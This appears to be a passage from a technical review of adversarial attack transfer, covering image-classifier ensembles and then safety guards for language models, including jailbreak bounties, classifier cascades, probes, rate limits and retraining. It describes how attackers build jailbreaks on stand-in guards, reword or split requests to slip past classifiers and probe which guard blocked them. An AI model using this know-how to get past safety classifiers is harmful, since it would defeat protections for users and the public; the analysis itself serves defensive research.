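DVERGE builds on Ilyas and colleagues' finding that classifiers rely on fragile features, which are useful on ordinary images but easy to alter. Its aim is to have each member rely on different ones. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train all the members in the ordinary way.
2. Pick two training images, such as a dog and a cat. For each member, alter the dog slightly until one of that member's internal layers responds to it much as it responds to the cat.
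3. Train every other member to label the altered image "dog".
4. Repeat with new pairs of images, choosing a new layer at random for each pass through the training data.

In symbols, let x be the cat, xₛ the dog and hⱼ the chosen layer of member j. The altered image x′ⱼ is the image z that

minimises ‖hⱼ(z) − hⱼ(x)‖², with no pixel of z more than ε from xₛ.

Each member i then learns to

minimise the sum of L(fᵢ(x′ⱼ), "dog") over all the other members j.

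The sum leaves out the images built to attack member i, so member i can keep its own fragile features while learning to ignore those that fool the other members. This is the main difference from adversarial training, which is meant to remove all of a model's weaknesses and usually lowers accuracy more.

To measure transfer, Yang and colleagues took 1,000 images that every member labelled correctly and attacked each member in turn, with ε = 0.03 (about 8 on the 0–255 scale). Only 3–6% of the attacks that fooled one member of a three-member DVERGE ensemble also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP. DVERGE therefore achieved the low transfer between members that ADP and GAL were designed to produce.

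They then attacked whole ensembles. In the transfer tests, they made 30 altered versions of each image and counted the ensemble as correct only if it labelled all 30 correctly. *Beware the Black-Box (2020)* explains that such tests show whether a defence prevents transfer, because attacks built against a stand-in model should fail if it does. The table gives accuracy for three-member ensembles at ε = 0.03.

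| Training | Unaltered images | Transfer from ordinary ensembles | Transfer from ensembles trained the same way | White-box attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADP | 92.8% | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 39.8% | 13.8% | 0% |
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 23.8% | 2.2% |

DVERGE nearly eliminated transfer between its members, but an attacker with the ensemble's weights could still fool it on almost every image. An attacker who knew the training method but not the weights was less successful, but still cut DVERGE's accuracy from 51.0% to 23.8% by training a similar ensemble and developing the attack on that. Publishing the method can therefore weaken the protection even if the developer keeps the trained models private.

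Adding classifiers to an ensemble does not always make it more robust, even when they are trained to fail on different inputs. When DVERGE ensembles grew from three members to eight, accuracy rose from 51.0% to 65.0% under attacks transferred from ordinary ensembles and from 2.2% to 10.7% under the white-box attack, with almost no change on unaltered images. With the same increase in size, GAL's accuracy under transferred attacks fell from 39.8% to 21.7%.

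Preventing transfer between every pair of models also gets harder as the ensemble grows. DVERGE has a setting for how far it alters the training images, and a larger value reduced transfer in ensembles of three. But with the same value in an ensemble of five, attacks transferred between one pair 79% of the time in one direction and 48% in the other. An average over all pairs could have hidden these high rates. Yang and colleagues could not explain them and used a smaller value for the larger ensembles.

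### Adding smoothness

TRS combines dissimilar gradients with smoothness, which its authors' bounds on transfer identify as the missing ingredient. For every pair of members, it adds this penalty to the ordinary loss:

a × |cos θ| + b × (the largest combined gradient length near the image)

Here θ is the angle between the two members' gradients, and a and b are weights. Taking the absolute value of the cosine favours gradients at right angles rather than opposite ones. For the other term, the training procedure searches the neighbourhood of each image for the point where the two gradients' combined length is greatest, then shortens them there, which makes the members smoother across the whole neighbourhood.

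*TRS* compares the method with its predecessors on CIFAR-10. It also tests two simpler versions of the method. One only separates the gradients, and the other also shortens them, but only at the training image. The figures are accuracy under white-box attacks.

| Ensemble | One step, ε = 0.02 | 50 steps, ε = 0.01 | 50 steps, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
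| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Separated gradients only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Separated, and shortened at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

A 50-step attack with half the permitted change fooled the ensemble with separated gradients on every image, yet that ensemble scored well above TRS against the one-step attack. A developer who relied on the one-step attack would have made the wrong choice. The cut-down versions also show that smoothness helps little unless it extends beyond the training images.

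TRS also resisted transferred attacks better when the alterations were large. At ε = 0.06, it labelled more than 25% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while every other ensemble compared stayed below 6%. Only TRS and DVERGE had low transfer between members. The paper describes the loss of accuracy on unaltered images as negligible.

However, TRS remained weak against a direct attack. Its accuracy of 15.1% at ε = 0.02 means the attacker succeeded on most images, with less change than the usual 0.03. The elastic-net attack, which keeps the total change small instead of capping the change to each pixel, reduced accuracy to 11.7% at one setting and 0.1% at a stronger one. The penalty also applies to every pair of models, so the number of pairs to train rises from three in an ensemble of three to 28 in an ensemble of eight.

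### Attackers who know the defence

PGD and the other attacks above are general-purpose, whereas an adaptive attack is designed around the defence. Several combined defences that looked strong have failed against adaptive attacks. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three of them and measured how much they had to alter each image, using the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

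| Combined defence | Images | Distortion, no defence | Distortion, combined defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Feature squeezing | Digits | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.601 |
| Generalist and specialists | Digits | 1.38 | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

Feature squeezing runs a classifier on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Its designers chose the two simplifications to complement each other, since reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few. Their detector was 99.74% accurate against attackers who ignored the defence. Warren He and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for the defence, and it evaded detection on every image they tried.

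On digits, fooling the combination took only 23% more distortion than fooling colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, it took less (0.601 compared with 0.945). A combination should not be easier to fool than one of its parts, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed smaller successful alterations.

The generalist-and-specialists defence uses one classifier for all ten digits and 20 more that each handle a subset. Its designers expected that no attacker could fool the generalist and all the relevant specialists at once. He and colleagues chose a false label for every digit image and found an alteration that made all of these classifiers agree on it.

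The three detectors are the closest match to layered guards, because the system rejected an image if any one of them flagged it. Separate groups had designed them without planning to use them together. He and colleagues combined the detectors' scores into one function that tracked the highest score, then searched for an image that fooled the classifier while keeping the function's value low. The required distortion rose by about 60% but stayed too small to see.

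Attacks on one detector also fooled another 18% to 96% of the time, depending on the pair. He and colleagues offer this transfer as the reason the combination added so little. Attacks built against either of two detectors fooled the third at least 92% of the time, so the third was nearly redundant. Attacks built against the third fooled the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. But the joint attack targeted all three detectors directly, so it did not depend on transfer.

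A more recent defence, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, builds its ensemble within a single network. It reads the image at several resolutions with added noise and combines predictions from different layers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the way the defence combined predictions severely masked the gradients. Using standard adaptive techniques at ε = 8/255, they reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. These figures correct an earlier version of the evaluation, in which a bug allowed alterations ten times too large and made the defence look worse than it was.

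Choosing an ensemble member at random for each image doesn't solve the problem either. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that ordinary PGD was extremely effective against such ensembles when the members had only standard training. The members shared an architecture, and the attack found images that fooled all of them.

Some defences remain robust under harder tests. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), the measured robustness of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences changed by less than one percentage point when the researchers used 17 attacks instead of one. A score that changes little as attacks are added is better evidence of robustness than a high score under a single attack.

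### The price of resisting a direct attack

Multi-step adversarial training protects an ensemble much better against white-box attacks than any method that only trains its members to fail on different inputs. Yang and colleagues trained three-member ensembles with adversarial training, with DVERGE, and with both, and tested them at ε = 0.03.

| Training | Unaltered images | Transfer from ordinary ensembles | White-box attack |
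|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DVERGE | 91.3% | 51.0% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 73.2% | 48.2% |
| Both | 81.4% | 75.3% | 44.1% |

Adversarial training, which doesn't try to make the ensemble members differ, resisted transferred attacks better than DVERGE did. At ε = 0.02, it kept 59.2% accuracy under a white-box attack, compared with 15.1% for TRS. Those two figures come from different papers, but DVERGE scored almost the same in both (10.2% and 10.5%), so the comparison is probably fair.

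Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nearly 17 percentage points compared with an ordinary ensemble. For a guard, a similar loss would mean many more false refusals, more missed attacks or both. Adding DVERGE to adversarial training recovered about four points but lowered accuracy under white-box attacks by about four. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a network has limited capacity, so learning more robust features leaves less room for diverse fragile ones.

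Training time matters less in choosing between DVERGE and adversarial training, because the two take about equally long. On one graphics card, a three-member ensemble took 1 hour to train in the ordinary way, 2 hours with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training.

The best choice depends on what the attacker can see. If the weights will stay private and attackers can only build attacks against ordinary models, DVERGE and TRS offer useful protection with little loss of accuracy, and training a single classifier on attacks built against other models is even simpler. That protection shrinks if attackers can imitate the defence, and it mostly disappears if they obtain the weights. Developers who expect the weights to leak need ensemble members that are individually robust, even if their weaknesses overlap.

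### Robust models as source models

Adversarial training can protect one classifier while making others easier to attack. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) prepared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. They built attacks against eight of the smaller models, half of them adversarially trained, and tested the attacks on 16 larger ones. The table shows how often the larger models still labelled the altered images correctly, so a lower figure means a more effective attack.

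| Source models | Adversarially trained targets | Ordinary targets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Switching to adversarially trained source models lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by about 6 points and that of adversarially trained targets by 35 points. A developer who tested a robust classifier only with attacks from ordinary models would therefore greatly overestimate its protection. Comparisons down each column are the most reliable, because the two kinds of target also differ in accuracy on unaltered images.

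Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary models rely more on textures and backgrounds, and differ in which ones they use. An attack that disrupts the shared features would then work on many models. Their evidence is a small set of images showing which pixels influenced each model, but the explanation fits earlier results on CIFAR-10, where attacks transferred best from smooth source models.

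The models in the experiment were only mildly robust. They were trained to withstand changes of up to 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale, but the attacks allowed changes of up to 16. Models trained to withstand larger changes might behave differently. The type of adversarial training also seems to matter. In the 2017 experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, attacks built against a classifier with one-step adversarial training fooled another classifier 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for attacks built against the ordinary version. The adversarially trained classifier's masked gradients made it a poor source model as well as a poor defence.

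Releasing the weights of a robust model therefore gives attackers a better source model to use against private systems, especially other robust ones. The model's own test scores don't measure this risk. Release also helps defenders. In the 2017 competition, most of the leading entries in the final round built on the released classifier. Awad and colleagues propose that evaluations should measure both how well a model resists attack and how well attacks built against it transfer to other models. A developer could run the transfer test before deciding whether to publish the weights.

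## Reducing transfer against language-model guards

An attacker who lacks a guard's weights has to develop attacks on a substitute model. Developers can make that substitute less useful by training guards on many kinds of attack, combining guards that take different inputs, and limiting what an attacker can learn from queries. Most tests of these defences measure how often attacks succeed overall. Very few check whether an attack built against one guard still works on another, so the claim that a defence reduces transfer usually rests on argument rather than direct evidence.

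### Private guards with no public relatives

A transferred attack works only if the guard shares a weakness with the attacker's source model. Two models may share weaknesses because they have overlapping training data or a common base model, or because one was trained to imitate the other, as Angell and colleagues found. A developer can therefore try to make a guard unlike any model an attacker can download, by training it on private data, starting from an unreleased base model and publishing no copies or close variants. The best support for this approach is Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that their image jailbreaks transferred only to near-copies of the source model.

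Anthropic's guards follow much of this approach. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes guards fine-tuned from Claude models, whose weights are private, largely on text that Anthropic generated. But the paper also explains the training method and prints example rules, leaving out some details for security. An attacker could use this information to train a similar guard from a public model. On images, DVERGE ensembles became much less robust against attackers who knew only the training method. The base models are also partly exposed. One classifier in Anthropic's production cascade is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and customers can query Haiku even though they can't see its weights.

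Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that an outsider can approximate a guard's behaviour from its responses. Attacks developed on such an imitation could transfer to the guard better than attacks developed on any public guard, so keeping a guard private also means limiting how freely people can query it.

There is little direct evidence on how much a private base model helps protect a text guard. A clean test would be to train the same guard from a public base model and from a private one, then compare how well attacks built on public guards work against each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of Nie and colleagues' altered pictures, even though both models are private. Keeping a model private also does not help with blind spots that most guards share.

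### Training on many synthetic attacks

Some guards recognise the wording of a published jailbreak and miss the same jailbreak reworded, as Bassani and Sanchez showed. Training on more varied attacks is the obvious remedy. Sharma and colleagues generate the variety from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and restricted content. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals and restrict help with acquiring controlled ones. Training proceeds as follows:

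1. A language model with no safety training writes requests and answers that cover both lists.
2. Automated tools vary these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, alone or in combination.
3. A language model writes further attacks from descriptions of known ones.
4. The researchers train one classifier on prompts and another on answers, and add a large pool of ordinary harmless text to limit false refusals.

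The classifier for answers gives a new score after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through.

Anthropic first tested a prototype built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The company invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, set them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242–7,417). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, although nine met that standard on more than six. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict to deploy.

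A later summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that a bug bounty against the first generation found one universal jailbreak. The paper reports none, so the two may describe different exercises.

The revised version used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and a much longer list of permitted topics. The researchers tested it on automated jailbreaks for ten questions about chemical weapons. These included 5,681 that used techniques absent from the training variations, including some designed to get past classifiers. The system blocked more than 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The researchers chose the thresholds using their jailbreak collection, which may make the result look better than it should.

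The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations (about 19 more refusals) and by more on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of variation tended to improve detection.

These figures show that the training generalised to new techniques, but not how well an attack fitted to a different guard would transfer. Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring that by replaying a tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme on several systems.

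| System | Attack success |
|---|---:|
| Model with no safety training | About 16% |
| Model trained to refuse | About 14% |
| With the prompt classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

Most of these prompts fail even on an unprotected model, probably because the testers changed the questions' meaning to get them past the guards. Of the prompts that would have worked on the model trained to refuse, the prompt classifier stopped about six in seven, and the answer classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. The second guard therefore added real protection, but determining whether the two fail independently would require the answer classifier's result on its own.

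The researchers then ran the same prompts through classifiers trained with the revised method, and even fewer succeeded. The testers had written the prompts against the prototype, so the revised classifiers were in effect held-out guards. But most of the prompts had failed on the prototype too, so a low success rate over all of them is little evidence of the transfer rate. Measuring the transfer rate would require counting how many of the prompts that beat the prototype also beat the revised classifiers. The researchers warn that nobody had targeted the revised classifiers in this test.

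The bounty also gives some evidence about ready-made attacks. None of the most successful reports relied on the well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. Testers did better by rewording questions to look harmless, or by getting very long answers that earned points from the automatic grader.

### Reading the prompt and answer together

The first-generation system divided the work between two classifiers, which gave attackers an opening. An attack got through if

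score of the prompt < t₁ and score of the answer < t₂,

where t₁ and t₂ are the two thresholds. An attacker could deal with these conditions more or less separately. Against the exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues, which reads both texts together, an attack has to satisfy

score of the prompt and answer together < t

at every point in the answer.

Reading the prompt and answer together should weaken attacks prepared on a guard that reads only one of them, because an answer that looks harmless alone may look suspicious next to its prompt. The advantage is smaller if the attacker's source guard also reads both, as many public guards do. Cunningham and colleagues tested each system with new attacks and did not replay attacks from one system on the other, so their results measure overall robustness, not transfer.

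Four jailbreaks got the first-generation system to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and testers took an average of 27 hours to find each one. Only one jailbreak did this against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. A single guard that saw the whole exchange therefore did better than two guards that each saw part of it, which matters when deciding whether to stack guards. The researchers note that a developer could also run an answer classifier beside the exchange classifier, but they tested the exchange classifier alone.

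Disguising a request or an answer can also make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Under two attacks that split up requests and disguised answers, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. An attack that has to get past more guards may need a heavier disguise and so produce worse answers, but the gap between those two figures suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others.

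The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues offset the increase with cascades. They used a small classifier as the screen at first, and later a probe.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Compute (first generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First generation, rebuilt | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
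| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production cascade with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The production cascade has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are small. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 1.7 expected at the two-stage cascade's rate and about 3.7 at the first generation's. This is weak evidence of an improvement over the two-stage cascade. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the bounty's terms and half of its questions changed over time.

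Most of the reported drop in false refusals can't be due to the exchange classifier, the cascade or the probe. In its summary, Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original system to 0.05% in the final one. But the rebuilt first-generation system already refused only 0.073% of live traffic (last column).

Some attackers are more capable than bounty hunters. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak of the two-stage cascade that produced detailed enough answers to every question, but experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and substantial effort.

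### Adding a probe of the protected model

To fool a probe, an attacker has to change how the protected model represents a request and still get a useful harmful answer. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than disguising text. A stand-in to develop the attack on is also harder to find, because the probe depends on the private activations of one particular model.

This may not prevent transfer. The same text prompt can exploit a pattern in two models even if they represent it with different activations, so an attacker might develop a prompt against a probe on a similar public model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probe failed against an adaptive attack, but that probe was much simpler than Anthropic's, which reads every layer and averages its scores over a run of tokens.

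Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on jailbreaks from people whose attempts were not in the training data. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe alone, slightly more than against a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the two guards' scores worked substantially better than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights using the test data, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

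This is only indirect evidence about transfer. The researchers measured how similarly the guards ranked all the exchanges, while an attacker cares about the few that each guard misses. The two guards' training was also loosely related, because the researchers trained the probe to reproduce the scores of another Constitutional Classifier, and imitation can pass on weaknesses. Training the probe on ordinary labels gave similar performance, but it might still change which attacks the probe misses.

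The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion calculations. Because a probe needs so little computation, it may be worth adding even if it reduces transfer only a little.

### Combining guards with weights or rules

AEGIS, a moderation framework from Nvidia, runs several guards and uses ongoing feedback to give more weight to the reliable ones. R2-Guard has a classifier for each category of harm and links the categories with logical rules, so that evidence of one harm can raise the score for a related one. Its developers report that it flagged far more jailbreak prompts than Llama Guard did, though Llama Guard is a weak baseline.

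The two designs should respond differently to an attack that transfers. When every guard scores the attack as harmless, reweighting the guards can't help, but rules sometimes can, if slightly raised scores in several categories add up to a block. An attack that lowers every score at once would defeat both designs. AEGIS also can't learn which guard to weight more heavily against a new attack until someone has labelled some examples.

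Either combination also needs testing with an attack aimed at its final decision. Ensembles of image models trained for diversity failed that test, even though attacks rarely transferred between their members.

### Attackers who can query the system

Operational defences work mainly against attackers who develop a jailbreak by trying variations on the live system and watching the responses. They are less effective against attackers who arrive with a finished attack, which they prepared on other models or copied from somebody else.

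If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success and the developer suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker has an 18% chance of succeeding before the suspension. With 100 attempts, the chance would be 87%. The limit hardly matters against an attacker who brings a finished jailbreak that works 60% of the time, because the first attempt will probably succeed. Lowering transfer and limiting attempts therefore reinforce each other, since an attacker whose jailbreaks rarely transfer needs many attempts and the limit allows only a few.

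Uniform refusals hide which guard blocked a request, which makes it harder for an attacker to work on the guards one at a time. Suppose that one variation in 100 passes each of two guards, independently, and that changes that get the attack past one guard don't make the other block it. An attacker who can see which guard blocked each request needs about 200 attempts on average, while one who learns only that the request was blocked needs about 10,000. The difference would be smaller if the guards share weaknesses, since a variation that passes one would then often pass the other.

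Uniform refusals conflict with other aims. When a classifier stops an answer partway through, an attacker can see roughly where it was triggered. When Claude Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to another model. This helps people whose harmless work was blocked, but an attacker also learns that the classifiers, rather than the model's own training, stopped the request.

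Monitoring accounts can reveal attacks that are not apparent from any single message. Wang and colleagues distinguish guards that judge one message from those that judge a whole session, and a developer can extend this to judging an account's whole history. When counting attempts, Cunningham and colleagues included only accounts with more than 5% of their requests refused, to leave out people who were using the bounty's free access for other purposes. That threshold is 100 times the rate at which the production system flagged ordinary traffic, which suggests that an account's refusal rate is a strong signal. A biologist or security researcher might also exceed the threshold, so a high refusal rate is a better reason to review an account than to ban it automatically.

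Bounty programmes leave out most of this protection. Anthropic told the testers of its prototype how the system was built and which of their submitted answers had passed, and it wanted them to keep trying. An ordinary attacker who sent thousands of blocked requests about weapons would risk losing their account. But a government or criminal group could have more money and patience than a bounty hunter, and can open many accounts.

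### Retraining after a new attack

Fast retraining is the only operational defence that also works against finished attacks, because it limits how long they remain useful. Anthropic had to retrain Fable 5 within days of its release on June 9, 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.

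Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30. The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed no dangerous ability that weaker models lacked. All eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit demonstration.

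The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles a variation designed to evade it. A retrained guard is also likely to be a near-copy of the old one, and Schaeffer and colleagues' image attacks transferred best between near-copies. Other attacks on the old guard may therefore still work on the new one. A developer can check this by replaying every known successful attack after each update, which would also produce the transfer rates that published reports lack.

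Retraining can reduce false refusals as well. Anthropic later updated Fable 5's broad biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Each such change moves the decision boundary that an attacker's surrogate model was meant to imitate, but it also allows some requests that the old version blocked.

### Safeguards in use in 2026

The largest developers now combine most of these defences. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists classifiers, safety training, access controls and offline monitoring. Access controls let the company treat users differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. A developer can make its public guards stricter if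 the people most likely to be wrongly refused can get access another way.

Anthropic uses that freedom to set a wide safety margin, deliberately blocking many requests that are probably harmless. The margin may be especially useful against transferred attacks, which often affect the held-out guard less than the source guard. Suppose an attack lowers a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.2 on the attacker's stand-in, but only to 0.4 on the real guard. The request gets through if the real guard's blocking threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.3. Anthropic presents the margin as protection against jailbreaks in general and gives no separate figures for transferred ones.

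The margin also produces false positives. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges flagged in the Sonnet 4.5 trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a wider margin, to allow for the model's greater cyber abilities, but fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

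OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, likewise lists several layers: training the model to behave well, isolating it in sandboxes, blocking harmful use, and monitoring. Some of these can limit harm even when an attack transfers to every guard. For example, a sandbox restricts what a model can reach, regardless of what the prompt leads it to attempt.

Public evidence of the effort needed to defeat these systems is uneven. The one serious weakness in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cascade took 30 hours to find. By June 30 nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. US government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong, though Anthropic's account gives no success rates from their tests. The UK AI Security Institute often found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 within hours, but it had access that ordinary attackers lack.

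Anthropic reports in the Fable 5.1 card that it found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its draft severity scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much ability they add, how many tasks they work on, how easily an attacker can use them and how easily others can obtain them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do scores 0 even if it gets past every guard, so the finding is narrower than it may appear. The scale is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but it can't replace an attack success rate.

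Fallback models also make success harder to judge, because a tester who doesn't record which model answered could mistake the fallback's reply for a successful attack. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information. Anthropic also said that its main safeguards are separate from the model, so overcoming the model's refusals doesn't disable them.

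### The defences compared

The table separates evidence about transfer from tests in which attackers could adapt to the defence.

| Defence | Evidence of reduced transfer | Adaptive testing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, distinct guard | Indirect and mixed, from image attacks | Outsiders can approximate a guard from its responses | Private data and base model; less outside scrutiny |
| Broad synthetic attacks | Indirect: blocked over 95% of jailbreaks using new techniques | About 4,720 hours on a stricter prototype | 0.38 points more refusals; 23.7% more compute |
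| Reading prompt and answer together | Not measured | 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts | 50% more compute than separate classifiers |
| Probe combined with a classifier | Indirect: the guards' scores were less correlated | 1 serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | About 1% extra compute; 0.05% of traffic refused |
| Uniform refusals, limits and monitoring | None expected; they make repeated attempts costlier | Bounties mostly leave them out | Less explanation for users; wrongly restricted accounts |
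| Fast retraining | Blocks one known technique over 99% of the time | Government testers examined the new safeguards but no rates are public | More false refusals in coding |
| Wide safety margin | Plausible but not measured separately | Tested only as part of whole systems | Many harmless requests blocked |
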